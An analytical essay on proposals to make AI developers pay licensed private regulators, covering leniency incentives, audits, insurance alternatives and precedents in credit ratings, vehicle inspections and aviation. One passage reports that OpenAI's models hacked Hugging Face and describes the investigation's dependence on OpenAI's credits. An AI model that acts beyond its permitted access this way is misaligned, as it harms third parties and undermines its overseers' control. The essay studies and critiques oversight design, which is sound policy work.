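# Requiring AI developers to buy oversight from licensed private regulators

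## What developers would have to buy, and why the purchase would be compulsory

A regulatory market is a system in which companies must buy regulation but can choose among competing private regulators licensed by the government. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, propose this system for artificial intelligence. A government would decide what regulation has to achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators would work out how to achieve it.

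The idea goes back to Hadfield's 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*, which treats legal rules as something that private suppliers can develop and sell where there is demand. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield 2020), a preprint dated December 2019, applied the idea to AI. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark 2023) reworked the proposal, and the law journal *Jurimetrics* published a longer version in 2026. Clark and Hadfield have both had ties to companies that would have to buy the service: Clark worked at OpenAI when the first version came out, and Hadfield was still advising OpenAI in 2023. These ties are relevant because the design lets AI companies pick who regulates them.

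### The two deficits

The proposal is easiest to understand by comparison with three existing kinds of regulation. In command-and-control regulation, the ordinary kind, government sets rules for what companies must do and punishes those that disobey. In self-regulation, companies or their industry bodies write the rules and check their own compliance. In outcome-based regulation, government sets a required result and lets each company decide how to reach it.

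Hadfield and Clark think that governments cannot regulate AI well by command-and-control, because they lack the technical skill to write detailed rules. They call this the technical deficit. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that higher salaries for government engineers would not be enough to close it, because companies keep most of the knowledge about frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, as trade secrets, and no established science predicts how a model will behave. By contrast, a car regulator can buy a car and crash it, and a drug company knows from the science of clinical trials which risks to test for and how to do the statistics. Hadfield and Freedman also say, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, that the people who understand the technology best are mostly the ones building and selling it.

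The laws partly support this. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which the Trump administration repealed in January 2025, required developers of the largest models to report the results of red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. The order did not specify which tests to run. The European Union's AI Act requires a risk-management system and relies on private standards bodies for much of the detail.

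Leaving the detail to industry standards produces what Hadfield and Clark call the democratic deficit, because people whom voters cannot remove end up making value choices. Their main example is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body whose technical committees consist largely of employees of the companies that will adopt the standards. The public has to pay to read an ISO standard. This mattered little when engineers were agreeing on screw threads and steel rails, or even when the Franklin Institute, a private body, drew up safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, since nobody disputed that boilers should be safe. But in 2021 ISO published a document on bias in AI systems that sets out statistical measures of unfair treatment. Elsewhere in the economy, courts and specialized regulators decide what counts as discrimination, through legal argument in which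 statistics are only part of the evidence.

The two deficits make each other worse. Governments that know they cannot write the technical rules leave the job to industry, which also makes the value choices those rules involve.

The diagnosis is persuasive but less general than it sounds. Hadfield and Clark themselves praise two European laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, for making substantive rules about how large platforms may use AI. The Digital Markets Act forbids the biggest platforms from ranking their own products above those of rivals. So legislators can write such rules when the forbidden conduct is easy to describe. The deficit matters when someone must first invent a way to measure what the law is meant to regulate.

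### The licensing cycle

The design involves governments, private regulators and the companies they regulate, which Hadfield and Clark call targets. A private regulator can be for-profit or nonprofit, but it must be independent of the companies it oversees.

Government first sets the outcomes that regulation must achieve. An outcome can be a number, such as an accident rate for autonomous vehicles below that of human drivers, or a principle, such as keeping public confidence in road safety. For biological risk, Hadfield's 2026 paper suggests that an AI model should not make it likelier that a non-state actor can develop a bioweapon than existing non-AI tools already do. Government sets these outcomes through ordinary public administration, which the authors think makes it legitimate to delegate the rest.

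Private regulators then apply for a license, and each must demonstrate that its methods achieve the outcome. The proposal differs from existing outcome-based regulation, in which the company itself must meet the target and decides how to do so. In a regulatory market, achieving the outcome is a condition of the regulator's license, and the regulator, which is independent of the company, turns that outcome into technical requirements for the company.

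A company would be legally required to contract with, and pay, a licensed private regulator. The regulator's power over its client would come from the contract and from a government authorization to impose requirements and collect fines. The 2019 version also included the power to revoke a company's license to operate.

The regulator largely decides how to use that power. It can write rules, inspect and penalize, as a government agency would. Hadfield and Clark are more interested in what they call regulatory technologies, tools that monitor or directly control what a company's systems do. A private regulator of self-driving cars might require access to the data the vehicles produce, then use machine learning to spot behavior that raises the risk of accidents. It might even have the technical means to change the vehicles' algorithms. A private regulator of banks might prescribe a particular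 technique for protecting customers' data, or let the banks propose techniques and then test whether they work.

The government audits the private regulators. It could track accidents and check whether one regulator's clients have too many, sample bank transactions at random to look for money laundering, or test the defenses of a system that a regulator has approved by attacking it. It can suspend, revoke or put conditions on the license of a regulator that fails.

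Companies are supposed to compare private regulators on cost and efficiency, not on how well they protect the public, because every licensed regulator must already have shown that it achieves the outcome the government requires. Suppose a government requires self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers. One regulator puts each new version of the software through weeks of track tests, and another monitors the cars' data as they drive and flags problems automatically. If both regulators' clients meet the requirement, both keep their licenses, and a carmaker will choose whichever is cheaper and less of a nuisance. The regulators therefore have a reason to invest in better methods.

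The license sets only a minimum standard, however. Most carmakers would have no added reason to choose a private regulator that cut accidents to half the permitted rate. Clark and Hadfield recognized this in 2019 and suggested rewards for doing better than required, such as favorable publicity from the government's oversight reports or a period of exclusive access to part of the market. Without such rewards, competition lowers the price of a given level of protection, but the level rises only when the government requires a better outcome.

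Two further rules are meant to preserve competition among regulators. Government could cap the share of the market that any one private regulator may serve. This would keep rivals in business and the threat of revocation believable, since a government can hardly close a regulator on which almost the whole industry depends. Government could also reduce the money, time and repeated tests a company needs to change regulators. In the 2019 version, the old regulator would hand over its test sets and the client's results so that the client does not have to start again. Easy switching also lets companies leave strict regulators for lenient ones, and the government's audit is the design's only safeguard against a race to the bottom.

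### Red-teaming for biological misuse

The 2026 article works through one case that directly concerns frontier models, the risk that someone uses a model to help create biological weapons. The government would announce a period in which it expected to license independent red-teaming companies, and a date by which every frontier model developer must have a paid contract with one. This requirement would apply to developers of both open and closed models.

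An expert group would then judge the applicants. Hadfield and Clark do not think anyone can yet write a numerical threshold for this risk, so the group would start from a general principle. A red-teaming company's work must justify "high confidence" that determined attackers, using the best known methods, cannot get a model to add to what non-state actors could already do. The group would decide what counts as high confidence and which methods are the best known. It would give early guidance to companies thinking of applying, make its first decisions on the first batch of submissions, and re-examine license holders often at first. Hadfield and Clark expect more specific requirements or metrics to follow with experience.

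Hadfield and Clark chose red-teaming partly because a market for it already exists. AI developers have hired outside testers such as the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, and in 2023 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to study biological risk. Hadfield and Clark predict that licensing would bring the nonprofits more philanthropic money or turn some of them into start-ups with investors.

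The example gives a concrete procedure but little detail on outcomes. A government can count car accidents and trace them to a regulator's clients, but it can't wait for biological attacks to happen so that it can count them. The expert group would mostly have to rely on the applicants' methods and test results, plus any attacks on the models that it commissions itself. Hadfield and Clark describe this as oversight focused on outcomes, but in practice it looks closer to experts judging technique. It also requires the government to have the kind of expertise whose absence was the reason for the proposal. The 2026 article concedes that governments would still need more technical staff of their own, though fewer than they would need to regulate every developer directly.

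### Seven regulators and three countries

The second worked example deals with companies that sell in many countries. Hadfield and Clark propose that countries license regulators from a common pool. They call the alternative, having diplomats agree on one set of AI rules for the world, "often a pipe dream" and point to a harmonization effort for medical devices that began in 1992 and failed after about twenty years.

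For example, seven private regulators could check whether facial-recognition systems treat demographic groups alike. Three would audit the training data to see whether it represents the population. Three would run statistical tests on samples of the systems' output. The seventh would convene panels of people, similar to juries, to decide whether test cases show fair treatment. Each country would license the regulators whose methods it trusts.

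| Method | Canada | Japan | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of training data (regulators 1–3) | licensed | licensed | not licensed |
| Statistical tests of output (regulators 4–6) | licensed | licensed | licensed |
| Jury-like panels (regulator 7) | licensed | not licensed | licensed |

A company that signs with regulator 1 can sell in Canada and Japan. One that signs with regulator 4 can sell in Canada, Japan and the Emirates. One that prefers regulator 7's panels can sell in Canada and the Emirates, and has to decide whether access to Japan is worth paying a second regulator. Each country can still set its own demographic targets, so the company may have to meet different targets in different places, but it deals with one inspection method instead of three.

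The saving depends on countries licensing some of the same regulators. If Japan and the Emirates had no licensed regulator in common, a company selling in both would again face two regimes. Hadfield and Clark count it as an advantage that a poorer country can rely on oversight that a richer one has already paid for. The earlier versions add the worry that if every government plans to rely on others in this way, all of them will spend too little on checking the regulators.

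### The case for compulsion

Some AI companies already hire outside testers voluntarily, but the main argument for making the purchase compulsory is that it would attract investment. Tools for regulating AI have few customers, so they attract little money and few engineers. In 2019 Clark and Hadfield compared the $16.5 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent on research and development in its 2017 fiscal year with the US National Science Foundation's entire spending that year, about $6 billion. The 2026 article cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory that only two percent of AI research concerns safety. A legal duty to buy would create customers. Investors could then back several competing approaches, and engineers who now do safety work inside AI companies could leave and sell their expertise. Clark and Hadfield gave the example of OpenAI's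 safety and policy team, which might become a start-up, prove to governments that its tools work, and sell them to the rest of the industry.

Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments could fund the tools themselves, even with top engineers on staff, because public agencies do not reward the risk-taking that new technology requires. They offer little argument for this. Their point about budgets is better supported, since fees from companies would cover at least part of the cost of regulation and less of it would depend on annual appropriations.

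Clark and Hadfield wrote in 2019 that a company might follow the standards of one professional body or choose a competing regime, but would not have "the option of remaining unregulated". This seems to be their strongest argument for compulsion. When testing is voluntary, the company decides what the tester examines and whether to act on the findings, and the companies with the most to hide can choose not to hire a tester. Developers already pay for outside red-teaming, but that is little evidence of whether they would pay somebody with the power to fine them.

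Some people could still evade the requirement. The 2026 article accepts that governments will struggle to reach bad actors, at home or abroad, once powerful models circulate freely on the internet.

The remaining argument is that private regulators would reduce the government's workload. If 1,000 companies built some kind of AI system, an agency would oversee perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of the companies themselves. The regulators would give the agency several independent sources of data, and each would have a reason to report a rival that was cheating. This would help with products like hiring software, which have many vendors. It would help much less with frontier models, because only a handful of companies develop them, and with so few clients, there might be room for very few regulators.

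### From drones to frontier models

The core of the design has hardly changed since 2019, but the problem it is meant to solve has. The first version, about "global regulatory markets", used commercial drones as its worked example. Slight, deliberate changes to an image that a person would not notice can make an AI system misread it, for example by classifying a panda as a gibbon. Private regulators would have tested drone makers' models against such attacks, including kinds the makers had never seen. A national aviation agency or even a single city could have licensed the regulators. Clark and Hadfield also allowed for a voluntary start in which a consortium of drone companies would authorize the regulators until a public agency was ready to take over. *What are regulatory markets?* (Jankovic 2020), a summary for the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Hadfield then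 directed, presented both routes.

By 2023 governments had begun to write AI laws, and the revision is largely a critique of them. It names the two deficits, drops the drone prototype and adds the seven facial-recognition regulators. It also shortens the long 2019 discussion of lessons from credit-rating agencies, Boeing, medical devices and British legal services. The 2026 article adds the red-teaming case and names the three countries. Hadfield's other 2026 paper discusses regulatory markets alongside two other proposals, official registries for frontier models and for AI agents.

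All versions of the proposal warn of capture, where a regulator serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. The 2026 article adds that the model "cannot fix a lack of political will" to regulate the technology industry, that a new layer of actors could make regulation more opaque and easier to game, and that the United States may be reluctant to try an untested system while it competes with China.

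Much of this system still has to be built. In April 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute brought together 33 experts to plan how to put the idea into practice. According to the institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, they found that governments still needed clear goals for safe AI and more technical expertise, and that licensing and insurance arrangements needed further work. They also called for pilot projects to test the approach and refine the tools for judging regulators.

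## Whether regulators competing for clients would lower their standards

A company that must buy regulation but can choose the seller has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Private regulators know this, and they know their rivals do too. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that competition would therefore make AI oversight more lenient. Weil compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers shopped for the agency that would rate their securities highest.

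Pressure from AI developers' customers is unlikely to stop regulators from lowering their standards. People who buy a toaster don't want it to catch fire, so the manufacturer has a reason to pay for honest tests. But much of the danger from a frontier model falls on people who never bought it, such as the victims of a cyberattack, and they have no say in which regulator the developer hires.

### When leniency pays

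Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict private regulator makes a profit of 50 a year. If it approved some systems that it ought to stop, it would attract more clients and spend less on testing, and its profit would rise to 80. Losing its license would cost it 200 in future business. Leniency therefore gains it 30 a year, against an expected loss of 200 times the chance that the government catches it and revokes its license that year. Leniency is profitable whenever that chance is below 15%.

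Keeping the chance of losing the license above 15% requires a government willing to revoke it, as well as good audits. Suppose audits catch a lenient regulator 40% of the time. If the government always revoked the license, leniency would cost the regulator 80 on average and nobody would try it. But if the regulator serves most of the industry, revocation leaves its clients without the oversight the law obliges them to buy, and they would have to stop selling until another regulator could take them on. A government that can't accept this might revoke in only one case out of four. The chance of losing the license then drops to 10%, and leniency becomes profitable. A fine could replace revocation, but it would have to exceed 75, or a year and a half of honest profit.

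The calculation also depends on what the other regulators do, which can create a race to the bottom. If the others are already lenient, a strict regulator loses clients. Suppose its profit falls to 10 and becoming lenient would restore it to 50, a gain of 40. The chance of losing its license would then have to exceed 20% to deter it. If the government could raise that chance only to 18%, it could keep a strict industry strict but could not make a lenient one strict again.

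Price competition makes matters worse because regulators have less to fear from losing a license that is worth less. If rivals bid down fees until a license was worth 100 instead of 200, the original 15% threshold would double to 30%. Hadfield and Clark want competition to produce cheaper and better methods, but it also weakens the penalty that deters regulators from lowering their standards.

### What an audit can catch

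Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits of results to prevent such a race, with rivals reporting any cheating they see. These audits work for common harms such as car accidents, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a government would tolerate one catastrophe per century among a regulator's clients. A strict regulator's clients run that risk, and a lenient regulator's clients run twice that risk. Over ten years, the strict regulator has about a 90% chance of having no catastrophes among its clients, and the lenient one about 82%. In most cases, the government would find no catastrophes under either regulator and couldn't tell which was lenient.

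For rare harms, then, the government has to license regulators based on expert judgment of their methods, as Hadfield and Clark propose for biological misuse. A regulator accused of leniency can answer that its experts disagree with the government's, and revoking a license over a disputed method is harder than revoking it over a count of accidents. The methods are also changing, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the techniques for evaluating them.

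Weil argues that a government that could check the regulators' technical judgments and resist pressure from powerful companies would have little reason to outsource the work. This is a little too strong, since spotting a bad test usually takes fewer people than inventing and running good ones. But with so few frontier developers, overseeing the regulators might take almost as much work as overseeing the developers directly. Experts at the Schwartz Reisman Institute's 2024 workshop called for more responsive government processes for overseeing private regulators.

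Having few developers also gives each one more power over its regulator. Hadfield and Clark say that a regulatory market needs "sufficient scale" to support several regulators. If six developers were divided evenly among three regulators, a regulator would lose half its clients if one left. A regulator of hiring software with 300 clients could offend any one of them without risking much of its business. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI, acknowledges part of the difficulty in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. It wants participation to be compulsory for catastrophic risks but thinks that a competitive marketplace "fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one." Having a single regulator would stop developers from shopping for leniency, but it would also remove the competition that justifies a regulatory market.

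Rival regulators might help expose cheating, but they normally can't inspect one another's clients. The best opportunity comes when a developer switches regulators, because the new one can look for what the old one missed. But in a small market, a regulator that reported a lenient rival might annoy the developers it hoped to win as clients.

### Independence and the $400,000 in credits

Independence rules have to cover more than fees and shareholdings. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigation used an estimated $400,000 in credits for running OpenAI's models, and that the researchers warned this could weaken the investigation.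 According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, OpenAI provided the credits free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as one involved in the incident.

The credits did not necessarily change the findings, but they show that an investigator can depend on a developer even when the investigator isn't selling its services. They also show that a developer that dislikes one investigation can be less generous with the next. The law could improve on voluntary testing by requiring developers to supply access and computing credits on fixed terms rather than as a favor. The investigator would still be relying on the developer's own model to help examine that developer's systems.

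Evaluators have tried to write their own independence rules in AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. According to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) also described a revolving door between evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund AI safety. The chief executive of Guidelight, for example, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

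A licensing agency could close some of these gaps with waiting periods and disclosure rules. But few people understand frontier models, and many of them have worked for a developer or might want to, so very strict rules would leave few to hire.

### A model of how to pay regulators

Government could also change how much regulators earn for being careful. Bova, Di Stefano and Han studied this in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) using evolutionary game theory, which examines which strategies prevail in the long run when players copy others who earn more and occasionally try something new.

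The model has 50 private regulators, 50 AI companies, and a government that sets the payments. Each regulator first chooses whether to invest in staff and tools. Those that invest are high-quality, and the rest are low-quality. In the main setting, a high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a low-quality one never does. Before any government payment, a high-quality regulator loses 1 and a low-quality one breaks even.

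The companies see what their regulator has chosen and then decide how to behave. They can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when they face a high-quality regulator.

In one model, companies race in pairs to develop a new technology. Skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. The prize is worth 100, averaged over the time safe development takes, and safety measures cost 1. Without effective regulation, two safe companies can expect 49 each. If one cuts corners, it can expect 60, while its safe rival loses 1. Both therefore cut corners, and each can expect only 30.

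A high-quality regulator forces a company it catches acting unsafely to slow to half the safe speed, which is enough to make safety the better choice. Under some conditions, companies left alone choose to be unsafe even though they would collectively do better by being safe. Bova and colleagues call these conditions the "dilemma zone". Given the payoffs and a speed advantage of 1.5, the zone covers disaster risks from about 33% to 78%.

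The paper compares two ways to pay the regulators. Under a bounty, the government pays 1.2 when a regulator catches an unsafe company. Under what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, it pays every regulator 1.2 but takes the money back from any that fails to catch unsafe conduct. The paper's formulas give these expected profits for a regulator:

| Companies' behavior | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant, high-quality | Vigilant, low-quality |
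|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a good regulator eliminates its own income. Once companies see that it can catch them, they behave safely, so it collects no bounties to cover its investment. It then stops investing, and companies go back to being unsafe. In the simulations, no regulator stays high-quality, and companies act as if the regulatory market did not exist. The bounty of 1.2 is also too small to cover the investment even when every company is unsafe; it would have to exceed about 1.67. A larger bounty would still not solve the main problem, because a regulator would earn nothing once companies behaved safely.

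The vigilant incentive pays regulators for deterring unsafe behavior. When companies adapt to the regulator's quality, only a high-quality regulator keeps its payment. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being high-quality, which is 1 in the model. Many, though not all, regulators in the dilemma zone then become high-quality. If companies drift into being safe regardless of the regulator's quality, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one earns 0.2, so regulators grow complacent and unsafe behavior can return.

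Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government agency that regulates companies directly and is equally good at catching unsafe behavior. The agency reduces risk more and eliminates unsafe behavior throughout the dilemma zone. The regulatory market still produces higher overall welfare, because its regulators stop investing when they can't deter anyone, while the agency keeps slowing companies whose risks are worth taking in the model.

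That result depends heavily on whether harm to outsiders is counted. In the basic version, a disaster harms only the company that causes it. For a purely illustrative case of language models with a disaster risk of around 50% and a fourfold speed advantage, the paper concludes that a regulatory market would mainly bring overregulation. When Bova and colleagues add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of getting the technology early, regulatory markets do much more good, and once such harm is large enough, overregulation is no longer an important concern. This version seems closer to frontier AI. It also weakens the main argument for preferring the market to a strict government agency, if the government could build one.

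The model does not settle whether competition would lower standards, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose. Bova and colleagues expect that companies would pay more to regulators that judge them favorably, and they leave collusion and capture to future work. Letting companies choose would widen the profit gap between strict and careless regulators, so the government would have to pay strict regulators more to offset it. In the invented example the gap was 30, so the government would need to promise each strict regulator, which earns only 50 from its clients, more than 30 a year. Someone would have to fund this, whereas Hadfield and Clark hoped that fees from companies would relieve public budgets.

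The model also assumes that the government eventually finds out what a regulator missed. If the government discovered only one miss in four, the payment would have to exceed 4 instead of 1. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government would still need to monitor AI companies itself, even if regulators were paid differently.

### Putting an insurer's money at risk

Weil would replace the licensed regulators with insurers. Developers would have to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would lose money on claims, and one that charged too much would lose the client. Insurers could hire the same specialists as a private regulator, monitor the developer during the policy, and make coverage conditional on fixing safety problems. Premiums could depend on the computing power used in training, the results of safety evaluations and how widely the developer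 deploys its models. A new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. The government would only have to set the minimum coverage and check that insurers can pay claims, so it wouldn't need to judge which models are safe.

This is an improvement for harms of ordinary size, but it does much less for catastrophes. Suppose a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its insurer has promised to pay up to $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is $10 million, so the premium reflects one percent of the expected damage. Weil accepts that for the most extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor and again has a reason to be lenient.

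Weil proposes to make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep targeted public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect. That oversight would need government expertise, and he objects to regulatory markets because the government lacks it. He also argues that tighter security, stronger containment and closer monitoring reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses. This is plausible for those measures but less so for safeguards against bioweapons, which prevent few of the ordinary losses that an insurer would have to cover.

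Several proposals would put more money behind the largest risks:

- Under shared residual liability, every frontier developer would owe part of the bill for a catastrophe that any of them caused. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would give companies a reason to monitor one another and could lead them to insure themselves jointly.
- Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes such a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and organize peer review of incidents.
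- With catastrophe bonds, described in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, investors put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster occurs. The money sits in a separate entity, so the developer's bankruptcy would not wipe it out, but the payout can't exceed what investors have put in.
- Trout (2024) suggests a compulsory disaster insurance program run by government, with a fee for each training run. Developers could not shop around, although a fee based on computing power alone would charge careful and careless developers the same.

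Insurers may also not want the business. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, and another insurer called the technology too much of a "black box." If nobody sold the required coverage, the mandate would amount to a ban. Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses, and that they can charge more when there is little evidence.

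Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example. That market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify its clients' precautions, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS says insurers often cannot see which AI models a client runs or whether its claimed controls exist. This problem mostly arises with businesses that use AI. An insurer covering a single frontier developer could demand access before signing, but it would then have the same difficulty testing the model as a private regulator.

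Insurers have money at stake only if courts make developers pay. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned California's policy advisers that insurance probably won't work without liability. A law that shielded certified developers from lawsuits would therefore remove much of the insurer's reason to be strict.

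## What happened in other industries that rely on private inspectors

Governments already leave much inspection to private bodies, and the inspected company often chooses and pays the inspector. In 2019 Clark and Hadfield drew lessons from four such arrangements: credit ratings, aircraft certification, medical devices and legal services. Economists have also measured how inspectors' behavior depends on who chooses and pays them, most usefully at garages in New York State and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

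| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Who oversees the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit ratings | The issuer of the bonds | The issuer | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Certification of Boeing aircraft | Boeing, from its own staff | Boeing | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Medical Device Single Audit Program | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Five governments jointly |
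| Legal services, England and Wales | The lawyer or firm in theory, the lawyer's professional title in practice | The lawyer or firm | Legal Services Board |
| New York emissions tests | The car's owner | The owner, at a fixed price | New York State |
| Gujarat pollution audits | The factory | The factory | Gujarat Pollution Control Board |

### Credit ratings and the growth of Fitch

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for these grades. In the 1930s regulators began writing them into financial rules, for example by forbidding banks to buy securities with low ratings, and in 1973 the SEC tied the capital that brokers must hold to the ratings of a few agencies it recognized. In the 1970s the agencies also started charging bond issuers instead of investors. An issuer without the right rating could not sell its bonds to banks or pension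 funds, so it had to buy one, much as an AI developer would have to buy oversight.

Unlike the proposed private regulators, credit rating agencies did not have to meet a required outcome. The SEC shielded them from lawsuits by people who had relied on their ratings, and courts accepted that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. When Congress gave the SEC more power over the agencies in 2006, it barred the SEC from regulating their methods. In the 2008 crisis, the agencies suddenly cut whole classes of mortgage securities from the top grade to junk.

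Congress created an SEC office in 2010 to review credit rating agencies every year. According to Clark and Hadfield, the office's public reports did not name the agencies that broke the rules, and the office could not bring enforcement actions itself. The SEC also couldn't credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's recognition, because so many rules and financial arrangements depended on the ratings.

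The crisis provides little evidence about competition, because two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the market. The growth of a third agency, Fitch, provides more. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, and the share grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to examine how the two older agencies responded.

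Becker and Milbourn found that where Fitch grew, the older agencies' ratings went up and explained less of the difference in bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, when Fitch's market share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment-grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits, and that competition weakens this incentive by reducing those profits.

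Accounting data predicted defaults no worse in the industries where Fitch grew, so harder-to-predict defaults probably don't explain the results. The results also held when Becker and Milbourn replaced Fitch's actual growth with a forecast based on its 1995 market share.

Later studies reached different conclusions. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after another agency, DBRS, did. It also found that regulatory pressure made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings. Competition may well have lowered the quality of ratings, but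 this evidence doesn't establish that it generally does.

### Garages that want the customer back

New York licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, but one that passes a car may get years of repair work from its owner. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 and found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

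Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood. Only about 7% of cars failed inspection, so with each extra rival a garage passed roughly one in a hundred of the cars it would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

The effect appeared only where a garage had customers to lose, so leniency is the likely explanation. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as a city police department's, did not respond to nearby rivals. New garages, which had to win customers quickly to survive, responded about four times as strongly as established ones.

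The effect also depended on how easily a mechanic could cheat. Erasing a car's stored fault codes just before the test can hide a problem, and the testing rules left more room for this with cars from model years 1996 to 2000 than with later ones. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones. So even when clients can choose their inspector, a test that is hard to manipulate can prevent much of the leniency that competition encourages.

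In 2010, New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its inspection garages, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Fewer than one garage in a hundred lost its license that year, which may have been too few to deter the rest.

Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Competition accounts for only part of this cheating, because even a garage with no rival nearby wants the owner's repair business. Some states avoid this conflict of interest by testing cars themselves. In *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder counted 11 states that used state-run facilities and 27 that licensed several private firms.

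### Boeing's own certifiers

The FAA left much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and no inspectors competed for the work. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after new flight software behaved in ways that Boeing had documented poorly and pilots had not been trained to handle.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at each manufacturer, who were paid by the company but reported to the FAA. Under a later program, it instead approved a unit inside the company. The unit chose its own staff, and the company managed them. After the crashes, the press reported that Boeing managers had discouraged employees from raising safety problems with the software.

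Government investigators had warned about weak supervision for years. A 2012 investigation confirmed FAA employees' complaints that their managers were overriding attempts to hold Boeing accountable. The managers had, for example, rejected a recommendation to remove the administrator of Boeing's certification unit. In 2015 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that one FAA inspector, responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff doing work on the agency's behalf, had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year.

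Clark and Hadfield argue that an independent start-up would have done better, because its engineers would not take orders from managers who wanted the plane approved quickly. That's plausible, but a start-up hoping to keep Boeing's business would feel some of the same pressure. The case is much stronger evidence that an agency can delegate the work and then fail to check it. More inspectors might not have been enough, since senior FAA officials overruled those who objected.

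### Lawyers who can hardly switch

England and Wales have had, on paper, something close to a regulatory market since the Legal Services Act of 2007. A government-appointed Legal Services Board approves and oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers. Anyone doing certain kinds of legal work, such as representing clients in the higher courts, needs a license from one of these bodies and pays it a fee. There were nine of these regulators when Clark and Hadfield wrote.

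In practice the regulators barely compete. They mostly grew out of the old professional bodies, and each oversees people with a particular title, such as solicitor or barrister. A solicitor who preferred another regulator would usually have to qualify for another profession. Law firms can switch more easily, but in 2019 they were only about a tenth of the market. Clark and Hadfield found that the regulators had mostly kept their old methods, and attribute this to how hard it is to switch.

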